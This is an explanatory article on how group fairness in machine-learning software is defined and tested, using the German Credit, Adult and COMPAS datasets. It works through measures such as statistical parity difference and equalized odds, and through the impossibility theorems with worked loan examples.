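# Group fairness in software engineering: how it is defined and tested, and why most of the testing uses tabular data

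## Fairness as something software can be tested for

Fairness testing means running software to find out whether it discriminates between people. The software usually learns its behaviour from past data (machine learning) and makes or recommends decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and bail. A tester picks a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not be a basis for unequal treatment, and checks how the software's output varies with it. Group fairness requires a system to treat demographic groups alike, as measured by statistics for each group.

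Lending is the usual example. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, built a small credit-scoring system from the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. Each applicant has one row, and twenty named columns hold facts a bank would want, such as the amount requested, the purpose, length of employment, age and housing. Data arranged in rows and named columns, usually with one row per person, is called tabular data. One row describes an applicant whom Verma and Rubin call Alice, a married 22-year-old skilled employee who wants to borrow 1,567 Deutschmarks over twelve months to buy a television. A further column records her credit as good.

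That recorded answer is the true label. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, here good or bad credit, and the category it assigns is its prediction. Verma and Rubin trained their classifier on 90% of the rows and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this with a different tenth held back each time. It gave Alice an 88% probability of good credit, so it predicted "good", which matched her true label. A prediction of "good" is the favourable outcome, the output a person would want.

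A "true" label is only what somebody recorded, so if the people who scored past applicants were harder on women, the labels are biased against women too.

A credit classifier can wrongly reject someone with good credit or wrongly approve someone with bad credit, and testers count these errors separately. The true-positive rate is the share of people with a favourable true label who get a favourable prediction, and the false-positive rate is the same share among people with an unfavourable true label. Verma and Rubin compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women, because the dataset contains no single women. The true-positive rate was 0.86 for both sexes. The false-positive rate was 0.70 for the men and 0.55 for the women, so the classifier wrongly approved men with bad credit more often than women with bad credit.

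The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is the favourable one, so it describes the people rather than the program. Working back from the published rates gives a base rate of roughly 69% for the men and 65% for the women. The program gave a good predicted score to 81% of the men and 75% of the women. Verma and Rubin attribute this difference to the men's higher base rate, though the same arithmetic suggests that the men's extra false positives account for most of it.

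### Fairness as a non-functional property

Software engineers distinguish what a program does from how well it does it. For a lending program, accepting an application and returning a decision is a functional requirement, while speed, security and reliability are non-functional properties. Fairness is also a non-functional property because a program can return a valid decision on every application and still turn down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

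Brun and Meliou (2018), in *Software Fairness*, compare fairness with security and maintainability, which engineers have learned seldom appear in a finished product unless developers attend to them from the first requirements onward. They argue that better learning algorithms would not be enough, because bias also comes from vague requirements, poor design, coding errors and unplanned interactions between components. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in a survey also called *Software Fairness*, likewise treat fairness as a non-functional property that engineers must specify, test and maintain.

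The classification affects how testers can judge whether their tests are thorough. When they check functions, they can use coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such measures do not apply to fairness. A credit scorer, for example, may run the same few lines of arithmetic for every applicant, so one test would cover all the code but reveal nothing about how the program treats women.

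Chen, Zhang and colleagues' survey of 100 papers, *Fairness Testing* (2022, final journal version 2024), builds on the standard definition of a software bug, an imperfection that makes a program behave differently from how it should. The survey defines a fairness bug as a flaw that makes a system's behaviour depart from the fairness condition required of it, and fairness testing as any activity designed to reveal fairness bugs by executing code. This excludes inspecting the source code by eye and proving mathematically that a program is fair.

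Under this definition, software can have a fairness bug only once someone has stated a fairness condition. Verma and Rubin tested one classifier against sixteen definitions of fairness, and it failed eight and fully or partly satisfied the other eight. So whether the gap between 81% and 75% is a bug depends on what the bank required.

### The steps of a fairness test

Chen and colleagues set out the steps in order, and the loan case can serve to follow them.

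Engineers begin with the requirement, which *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) argues must be unambiguous and verifiable. "Treat all applicants equally" does not meet this standard because no observation could show whether the program complies. A usable requirement might be that the share of women approved must be within five percentage points of the share of men approved. Writing such a requirement can be the hardest part of the job. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) describes knowledge about fairness as scattered across law, ethics and engineering, with practitioners often disagreeing over which notion applies and how much accuracy to give up for it.

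The tester uses the requirement to derive a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails. A calculator's oracle might check that two plus two gives four. A single loan decision cannot be checked this way, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the applicant's sex affected it, so the oracle has to compare outputs across people. In the example, it fails the program if the two approval rates differ by more than five percentage points.

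Next, the tester either samples inputs from existing records or generates artificial applicants, then runs the program on them and records the outputs. With approval rates of 81% and 75%, the classifier fails, but the same outputs would have passed if the bank had allowed a gap of ten percentage points. At this stage, engineers should also judge whether the tests were adequate, meaning that they would have exposed a fairness bug if there was one.

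A failed test leads to a bug report, which should let colleagues reproduce the failure and trace its cause. The cause may lie outside the classifier, where studying the decision rule alone would not reveal it. Brun and Meliou cite E-Verify, the system American employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. Its rejection rates were 30 times higher for naturalised citizens than for citizens by birth, and 50 times higher for legal nonimmigrants, because errors were more common in one of the government databases behind it.

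The engineers then repair the software and run the tests again, because fixing one bias can worsen another. Brun and Meliou report a case in which constraining a learning system not to discriminate by gender made it discriminate considerably more by race. Once the software passes, the bank can put it into use and keep monitoring it on real applications.

Chen and colleagues found that research on these steps deals mainly with generating inputs and identifying oracles, and leaves the other activities largely open. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 professionals working on AI projects at a large South American software company, and found that they relied more on ad hoc, iterative checks than on any standard method. The study covers only one company, but it suggests that the sequence describes how a fairness test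 should run, not necessarily how practitioners run one.

### Groups and individuals

The five-point rule is a group requirement. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar individuals alike, which is judged by comparing pairs of cases. Defining "similar" is difficult because someone has to decide which differences between two applicants a lender may consider.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in an earlier paper also titled *Fairness Testing*, avoided most of that difficulty with a strict version. Under causal fairness, changing only the protected attribute must not change the output. To test this with Alice's row, a tester would change only her sex. The German data combine sex and marital status in one column, so the tester would replace "married or divorced female" with "married male". The second applicant is also a 22-year-old skilled employee hoping to buy a television for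 1,567 Deutschmarks. If the program approves one applicant and refuses the other, it violates causal fairness. Verma and Rubin's classifier also failed a causal test of this kind.

An individual test needs only one pair because causal fairness is a claim about every possible applicant, and one counterexample refutes it. The tester does not need to know whether Alice deserves a loan, since the oracle only checks whether the two outputs match. A single matching pair proves very little, so testers try many.

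A group test cannot work this way, because an approval rate is a property of many people. If the program approves one man and refuses one woman, the rates for men and women could still be equal or very unequal. The tester needs enough people from each group to estimate both rates. The people in the test set should also resemble those who will apply, because fairness properties often reflect the population as well as the software, as Brun and Meliou observe. If the requirement concerns true-positive rates, the tester also needs true labels, and only women with good credit count towards the women's rate, which shrinks the usable sample.

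Either test can miss what the other finds. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank whose applicants are green or purple. Its program approves 30% of the purple applicants at random, and the 30% of the green applicants who have the most savings. A group test finds nothing because the approval rates are identical, even though the program applies different rules to each colour. A group test can also miss a program that favours one group in some circumstances and disfavours it in others, because the effects can cancel out in the totals.

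A program can also pass the causal test and still disadvantage a group. If developers delete the protected attribute from the data, the program passes automatically, because changing a value it never receives cannot change its output. Other columns may still correlate with the deleted attribute. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of American cities would get free same-day delivery. Galhotra and colleagues note that the software did not explicitly consider race but still excluded minority neighbourhoods, because race correlated with other inputs.

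The two tests are mathematically linked, but only under a condition that real applicants rarely meet. If every possible combination of attributes is counted once, each man has a female counterpart who is identical in every other attribute. A program that approves 40% of the men and 30% of the women must then approve the man and refuse the woman in at least 10% of the pairs. Galhotra and colleagues proved more generally that, over all possible inputs, the gap between groups can never exceed the share of inputs for which changing the protected attribute changes the decision. Real applicants do not come in matched pairs, so this limit may not hold for them. Where men earn more than women on average, a program that uses only income can produce a large gap between the groups and still make the same decision for any man and woman who differ only in sex.

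For the same reason, a bank may be unable to satisfy both requirements. In Brun and Meliou's example, if everyone above a certain income gets a loan, applicants who differ only in race get the same answer, but the race with lower incomes receives loans at a lower rate. If the bank equalises the rates instead, some people of that race will receive loans on incomes at which the bank refuses applicants of another race. Only a degenerate policy, such as lending to nobody, satisfies both requirements. I would not call this conflict a defect in either definition, but testing cannot resolve it, so the bank has to choose between them.

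### How the subject arose

Questions about fairness in testing are older than machine learning. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment and in federally funded universities, researchers began to ask whether entrance and hiring tests met the new standard. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the first quantitative measure of test bias to T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service, who called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for members of a group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true-positive rates, a criterion that machine-learning researchers reintroduced in 2016. The early work largely stopped after 1976, with no agreement on which criterion to prefer. Chen and colleagues date the first software-engineering research on fairness to around 2008, although the paper they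 cite, *"Fairness Analysis" in Requirements Assignments* by Finkelstein, Harman and colleagues, is about how Motorola could share out 35 proposed handset features fairly among four telephone companies. Discrimination against people became a target for automated testing in 2017, when Galhotra and colleagues published Themis, a tool that generates its own test inputs. FairWare, a workshop on software fairness, followed in 2018. Of the fairness-testing papers that Chen and colleagues had found by spring 2023, 89% had appeared since 2019.

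## How people are divided into privileged and unprivileged groups

Before comparing rates between groups, the tester chooses a protected attribute, reduces its values to two groups, names one privileged, and decides which outcome counts as favourable. The privileged group is the one the tester assumes the system treats better, and everyone else belongs to the unprivileged group. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) illustrates this division with Amazon's recruiting software, where sex was the protected attribute, men were the privileged group, and women were the unprivileged group.

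d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, leave these choices to decision makers and experts in the field where the software will operate. Researchers can also take them ready-made. IBM's AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, is an open-source toolkit that loads the standard datasets with the groups already drawn. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022), for example, adopts the toolkit's default preparation of one dataset, including its two-group versions of sex and race.

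### Choosing the attribute

Most researchers divide people by sex or gender. Chen and colleagues counted the attributes used in 100 papers they had collected by spring 2023. Sex or gender appeared in 89 papers; race, ethnicity or skin tone in 57; and age in 41. These figures add up to more than 100 because many papers used several attributes. Country or nationality appeared in eight papers, occupation in six, religion in three, and ability and social status in two each.

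The available data account for much of this. In the 21 tabular datasets that Chen and colleagues list, the attributes testers use are always sex, race or age. Religion, occupation and sexual orientation appear among the text datasets. Convenience also plays a part. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) used sex throughout because some of its algorithms accept only attributes with two values. Sex was the only protected attribute with two values in its three datasets, and the only one they shared.

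Anti-discrimination law protects far more attributes than fairness research usually tests. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, compiled the attributes protected under eight legal sources, then looked for them in 36 tabular datasets and in 142 machine-learning papers that used them. None of the datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded a disability or health condition, but no paper used it as a protected attribute. European data-protection law restricts the use of data on religion and health, which helps to explain why such columns are scarce, but not why researchers neglect wealth and social class, which more of the datasets record. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers overlook wealth partly because it is often an ordinary input or the outcome a model predicts, and partly because people tend to regard it as deserved.

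### Reducing the values to two groups

Besides German Credit, two datasets recur in this research. Adult contains American census records on 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and takes its name from a risk-scoring tool that American courts use. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The table gives the default groups in AIF360.

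| Dataset | Favourable outcome | Attribute | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Men | Women |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Race | White | Non-white |
| German Credit | Good credit | Sex | Men | Women |
| German Credit | Good credit | Age | Over 25 | 25 or under |
| COMPAS | No reoffending within two years | Sex | Women | Men |
| COMPAS | No reoffending within two years | Race | Caucasian | Not Caucasian |

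For German Credit, AIF360 derives sex from a column that combines sex and marital status. According to Simson and colleagues, this is a widespread mistake, because the column does not contain enough information to determine sex. Of the 22 papers in their sample that used German Credit, ten had extracted sex from this column. The rates for men and women that Verma and Rubin calculated may be unreliable for the same reason.

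Race has to be simplified more. The documentation page *adult*, written for users of the statistics language R, lists five racial categories: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and Other. AIF360 keeps White and merges the other four into "Non-white". The White category is itself mixed. Simson and colleagues note that the American government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so a test using these categories would count an Arab American as privileged.

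COMPAS has six racial categories, which researchers can reduce to two groups by merging categories or dropping some of them. By default, AIF360 merges everyone who is not Caucasian into one group. A newer interface to AIF360 has an option that keeps only Black and white defendants. The documentation of Responsibly, another fairness toolkit, gives the counts for a version of the dataset with 6,172 people: 3,175 African-American, 2,103 Caucasian, 509 Hispanic, 343 Other, 31 Asian and 11 Native American. Dropping the four smaller categories removes 894 people, about one in seven. Merging keeps them in the data, but African-Americans then make up 78% of the merged group, so the group's rate of favourable outcomes mostly reflects how they are treated. If a program switched from giving all 11 Native Americans the favourable outcome to giving it to none of them, the merged group's rate would fall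 by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers had handled race in the COMPAS dataset. Of these, 38 dropped people, 20 merged categories, and one kept the data as they were. Fifty-three of the papers ended up with two groups. Few papers described the choice and fewer justified it. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce race to two groups because their methods are then more practical and easier to compare.

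Age is a number, so the tester has to pick a cut-off. For German Credit, AIF360 attributes the split at 25 to a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders. *FairContrast* (2025) uses the same age because earlier research found that this split had the highest potential for discriminatory impact. Choosing a cut-off because it produces a large gap is a sensible way to look for discrimination in one dataset, but the result is not evidence that young people in general face a gap of that size.

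Researchers have since applied the cutoff of 25 to datasets that were not used to choose it. AIF360 uses it for Bank Marketing, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's telephone sales campaign, with a note that this follows the German data. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) kept 25 for a set of consumer loans so that its results would be comparable with other studies, although the statistics pointed to a split at 23. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* instead divided the Portuguese bank's customers at their median age, 38. AIF360 is itself inconsistent about people aged exactly 25, who are unprivileged in the German Credit defaults above but privileged in another interface to the toolkit.

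These details can decide which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found seven different preparations of Bank Marketing in nine papers, differing in the version of the data, the protected attribute and the treatment of age. They trained 13 models on each preparation and ranked them separately by predictive performance and by how equal their error rates were across groups. They then compared the rankings between preparations, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.75 for predictive performance but 0.04 for fairness. In one run, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second-least fair under another. Several things differed between the preparations at once, so the experiment does not show how much of this was due to the age cut-off. Still, a paper that reports that a model was fair "on Bank Marketing"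 is incomplete unless it also describes how the data was prepared.

### Naming the privileged group and the favourable outcome

For COMPAS, AIF360 codes women as privileged and men as unprivileged in both of its interfaces. The documentation doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that women in these records have the favourable outcome more often than men. That outcome means that nobody accused the person of a new crime within two years. On this reading, "privileged" refers to the group that does better in the dataset, whatever its position in society. A worked example in the AIF360 documentation for the same dataset makes men privileged, so someone who copies it can reverse the default coding by accident.

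Which group is labeled privileged matters because measures of group fairness usually subtract the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. In Verma and Rubin's test, 75% of the women and 81% of the men got a good predicted score. If men are labeled privileged, the difference is −6 percentage points, which a reader will take as a disadvantage for women, but the same predictions give +6 if women are labeled privileged.

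Swapping the favourable and unfavourable outcomes has a similar effect. Bad scores were predicted for 25% of women and 19% of men, so with men privileged the difference becomes +6 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates changes in size as well as direction, because the women's rate is 0.93 times the men's for good scores but 1.32 times the men's for bad ones.

It is usually obvious which outcome a loan applicant wants, but the better outcome for customers in the Bank Marketing dataset is less clear. Its label records whether a customer took out a term deposit after a sales call. A sale benefits the bank, but the customer may have been better off keeping the money available. Calling the sale "favourable" treats a gap in sales between groups as a gap in benefits, which needs to be justified.

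Testers assign the privileged label before they run the test, so the result can contradict it. The German Credit labels favor men, as most people would expect. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) reports that women were 27% more likely than men to have a "bad" credit rating, though this depends on the disputed sex column. In COMPAS, a tester who assumed that men are privileged would find that women get the favorable outcome more often. An oracle that fails a program only when the difference is negative, meaning that the unprivileged group does worse, would miss this gap. d'Aloisio and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting only the size of the difference, so their figures show gaps in either direction but not which group is worse off.

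### What two groups hide

A program can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, and still treat some combinations of sex and race very differently. Suppose it gives the favourable outcome to four subgroups of equal size at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Black | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both races | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

White women and Black men get the favourable outcome less than half as often as white men and Black women. A tester who only compares men with women, or white people with Black people, finds no difference because the subgroup differences cancel out and all four of these groups average 0.5.

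Intersectional fairness concerns groups defined by several protected attributes together. A tester can measure it as the largest gap between any two subgroups, which is the highest favourable rate minus the lowest:

largest gap = max *r*(*s*) − min *r*(*s*)

Here *r*(*s*) is the favourable rate in subgroup *s*, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all subgroups. In the example the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a system with the same favourable rate in every subgroup would score zero. The measure is never negative and does not require naming a privileged group, so it avoids the problem with signs.

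d'Aloisio and colleagues use this measure, under the name "worst-case scenario", to evaluate FairRF, a method for training fairer classifiers. FairRF builds random forests, which are classifiers that combine the predictions of many decision trees. It varies the forest's settings and also flips the protected attribute in a share of the training data, from 10% to 100%, so that some men appear as women and the reverse. The idea, which comes from earlier research, is that more varied values of the protected attribute make the trained classifier fairer. An evolutionary search scores each candidate on its accuracy and on its gap in favourable rates, recombines the best ones, and repeats this for 25 generations. At the end, the engineer gets a set of classifiers in which none beats another on both scores, and can choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

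The evaluation compared FairRF with 26 other methods on 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with 20 repetitions on different splits of the data. On German Credit, with age as the only protected attribute, an ordinary logistic regression left a gap of 0.202 between the two age groups. FairRF's classifiers averaged a gap of 0.058 and were slightly more accurate (75.6% against 74.8%). For sex in Adult, the gap fell only from 0.188 to 0.164.

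For the intersectional test, d'Aloisio and colleagues compared FairRF with FairHOME on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, each of which has two protected attributes. FairHOME combines several classifiers trained on altered versions of the data and had outperformed earlier intersectional methods. They counted how often each method produced a result that no competitor beat on both fairness and predictive performance, and FairRF did so most often for every pair of measures. This is good evidence that FairRF offers better trade-offs than FairHOME on these three datasets. However, the count does not measure how large a gap remained between subgroups, which a bank or a court would need to know.

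One of the intersectional measures in the comparison is also questionable. Besides the largest gap, d'Aloisio and colleagues use an average over subgroups, but their formula averages the favourable rates themselves. For the four subgroups above it gives 0.5, the same result as if every subgroup had a rate of 0.5. Lower scores also count as better, so a program could improve its score by refusing more people.

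FairRF also assumes that every protected attribute has two values. Its subgroups in the Adult dataset are therefore white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, so a Black woman and an Asian woman are in the same subgroup. Intersectional testing of this kind creates more specific groups by combining attributes, but it still merges different values within each attribute.

Undoing that merging can leave subgroups too small to judge. With the two-way split of race, the smallest of the four subgroups in the COMPAS counts from Responsibly is white women, with 482 people. Keeping all six racial categories gives twelve subgroups, two of which, Asian women and Native American women, contain two people each. The favourable rate for each of these two subgroups can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Since the largest gap depends on the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates, tiny subgroups tend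 to produce a large gap by chance even when the program is fair. Dropping these women from the data makes the gap steadier, but the test can then find nothing about them. It is more honest to report their results with the counts and say that there are too few people to judge, or to collect more data.

### Whose categories

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that fairness means different things in different cultures, but that current testing applies Western demographic categories and Western ideas of equity and harm as if they were universal. A system can then pass a fairness test based on one culture's definition and be used around the world. They also criticise using the majority group's results as the benchmark, because it makes every departure from the majority look like a deficiency.

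Barcomb and colleagues would involve the affected communities in deciding what a test should look for, build datasets for particular countries and cultures, and record disagreements between communities instead of settling on one correct answer. They also want evaluation to allow for communities rejecting the system entirely. They concede that community values can conflict with each other and with the test. For instance, an oracle that requires full transparency may conflict with a community's wish to keep some of its knowledge private. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it does not establish how often harmful systems have passed culturally narrow tests. The standard datasets support part of their complaint, since "Non-white" defines four different populations by exclusion.

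Measuring group fairness still requires categories. To calculate the share of women who get loans, someone has to decide whom to count as a woman, and a ban on discrimination is hard to enforce unless the law states which grounds it covers. The main grounds also appear in legal sources from outside the West. Simson and colleagues compared eight legal sources, including the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Arab Charter on Human Rights and the declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as well as American and European law. All eight cover race and religion in some wording, as well as sex or gender.

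The same comparison partly supports the critics. Age, the third most common attribute in fairness testing, appears in only four of the eight sources. Language appears in six, including the African, Arab and Southeast Asian texts, yet tests on tabular data rarely use it. The need for stated categories is a good reason to keep using categories, but it does not justify the particular ones testers have inherited. A bank in Nairobi testing its lending software could define groups by language as precisely as an American bank does by race, if it records the language its applicants speak.

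## The main measures of group fairness

A small loan example is enough to define the common measures and show where they conflict. A bank receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. According to the true labels, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are creditworthy. The bank's classifier approves 80% of the creditworthy men and 30% of the other men. It approves 70% of the creditworthy women and 20% of the other women.

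| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 60 | 40 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 48 | 28 |
| Not creditworthy | 40 | 60 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 12 | 12 |
| All approvals | 60 | 40 |

In the formulas, *A* is the protected attribute, with 0 for the unprivileged group (here the women) and 1 for the privileged group (the men). *Y* is the true label and *Ŷ* is the prediction, and for both, 1 is the favourable outcome. The women's true-positive rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1), is the probability that a creditworthy woman gets a loan, which is 0.7. Their false-positive rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 0), is 0.2.

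### Three requirements

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable outcomes in both groups:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1)

The bank fails the requirement because it approves 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The formula does not use the true labels, so it makes no difference who was creditworthy. The requirement has no single inventor, and papers were using it by 2009.

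The other two requirements come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

People who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their sex. The bank fails this test too, because that chance is 0.7 for women and 0.8 for men.

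Equalized odds is stricter, because it requires equal false-positive rates as well:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Under equalized odds, once we know whether an applicant is creditworthy, the applicant's sex gives no further information about the bank's decision. Despite its name, the measure compares probabilities, not odds in the statistical or betting sense.

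### Four measures

Each requirement demands exact equality, which a test on real applicants will almost never find. Testers therefore measure how far a system departs from it. For the bank, the four usual measures are:

SPD = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1) = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20

DI = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) ÷ P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

EOD = TPR₀ − TPR₁ = 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10

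AOD = ½ [(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (TPR₀ − TPR₁)] = ½ [(0.20 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.80)] = −0.10

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and the subscript gives the value of *A*. Statistical parity difference (SPD) and disparate impact (DI) measure departures from statistical parity. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) measures departures from equal opportunity, and average odds difference (AOD) is meant to measure departures from equalized odds. Equality corresponds to a DI of 1 and to a value of 0 on the other measures, with a qualification for AOD explained later.

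SPD and DI compare the same two rates, but a gap that looks small on one can look large on the other. If a strict lender approves 4% of men and 2% of women, SPD is −0.02, while DI is 0.5, lower than the bank's 0.67. The difference is more useful to someone concerned with how many women lose out, and the ratio to someone concerned with a woman's relative chances. DI is named after a doctrine in American discrimination law, but *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to treating the ratio or its customary 80% threshold as that doctrine.

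*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the AIF360 toolkit, defines all four measures. The toolkit can also calculate SPD and DI from the true labels alone, before anyone trains a classifier. The measures then compare base rates. For the bank, these are 0.40 and 0.60, which give an SPD of −0.20 and a DI of 0.67, the same values as for the classifier's decisions.

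### Why equal error rates do not give equal approval rates

Suppose the bank improves its classifier so that women get the men's rates, 0.8 and 0.3. It now approves 32 of the 40 creditworthy women and 18 of the other 60. Equalized odds holds exactly, so EOD and AOD are both zero. But the bank still approves 60 men and only 50 women, so SPD is −0.10 and DI is 0.83.

The remaining gap follows from the base rates. If *p* is a group's base rate, its approvals come partly from the creditworthy share *p* and partly from the rest:

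approval rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's removes the first term and leaves

SPD = (TPR − FPR) × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

For the bank, this is (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.10. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so it is useless. If base rates differ, therefore, no useful classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Greater accuracy makes the conflict worse. A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its SPD is the whole difference in base rates, −0.20.

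SPD depends on who is in the test set. If the bank tested its original classifier on equal numbers of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants of each sex, it would approve 55% of the men and 45% of the women. SPD would shrink from −0.20 to −0.10 without any change to the software, so a published SPD means little without the base rates of the people in the test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, found that earlier studies had tested large language models on artificially balanced data of this kind. When they ran the same methods on balanced and realistic test sets, the fairness results were 36.2% to 138.4% better on the balanced sets. The arithmetic above can explain only part of this improvement, because it applies to SPD and not to the error rates.

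### Calibration and the impossibility results

Many systems output a probability first and then apply a cut-off to turn it into a decision. These scores are calibrated within groups if a given score means the same thing for each group. In lending, for example, 70% of the men who score 0.7 must turn out to be creditworthy, and so must 70% of the women who score 0.7. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without this property, a loan officer would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

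Predictive parity, a related property for yes-or-no decisions, requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be equal across groups. In lending, PPV is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. The bank's original classifier has a PPV of 48/60 = 0.80 for men and 28/40 = 0.70 for women. Giving women the same error rates as men achieves equalized odds, but it lowers women's PPV to 32/50 = 0.64 and so moves the bank further from predictive parity.

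This conflict was at the centre of a public dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that ties the quantities together:

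FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or approves nobody. To give women the same TPR and PPV as men, both 0.8, the bank would have to cut the women's FPR to 0.13 while the men's stayed at 0.30.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, according to the records. Some imbalance in error rates was therefore unavoidable at any cut-off where predictive parity held. Chouldechova also worked out what it would cost to equalize the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk while holding PPV at the white defendants' 0.59. The tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who did go on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up exact predictive parity, since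 even a small difference in PPV leaves much more room to balance the errors. (Criminal-justice papers count reoffending as the positive outcome, so their "false positives" are errors against the defendant, whereas a false positive in lending gives someone a loan.)

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require that creditworthy applicants have the same average score in both groups and that uncreditworthy applicants do too. No scoring method can satisfy all three conditions unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

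The bank's figures show why. Calibrated scores must average out to the base rate, so the men's scores average 0.6 and the women's 0.4. Let *g* be the average score of creditworthy applicants and *b* that of the others, and suppose both are the same for men and women. Then

0.6*g* + 0.4*b* = 0.6 (men)

0.4*g* + 0.6*b* = 0.4 (women)

The only solution is *g* = 1 and *b* = 0, so every creditworthy applicant scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With imperfect predictions, at least one of the averages must differ between men and women. For instance, if uncreditworthy applicants of both sexes average 0.3, creditworthy men average 0.8 and creditworthy women average 0.55.

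Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with equalizing one kind of error across groups, or one weighted sum of the two kinds, but not both kinds. Even this can require making predictions worse. Unless engineers can improve the scores for the worse-predicted group, they have to worsen the other group's scores by giving randomly chosen members that group's base rate instead of a real prediction. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to such randomization in health care or criminal justice.

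The theorem about scores concerns average scores, not the decisions a bank makes with them, so calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) sets out when this can happen with a single cut-off. In each group, the share of creditworthy people must be at least as high as the cut-off among those approved and below it among those refused. The bank's improved classifier meets both conditions at a cut-off of 0.5. Among the women, 64% of those approved and 16% of those refused are creditworthy; among the men, the figures are 80% and 30%. If the bank scores each applicant with the percentage for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated within groups and the decisions satisfy equalized odds. However, these scores discard every finer distinction between applicants, and predictive parity still fails.

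Most testers also don't require exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models can satisfy supposedly incompatible requirements if small gaps are allowed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which the theorems often overstated the practical trade-off. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusted a classifier's outputs to bring statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity closer together, with little loss of performance. However, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their conditions can all hold only when the data allow nearly perfect prediction or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

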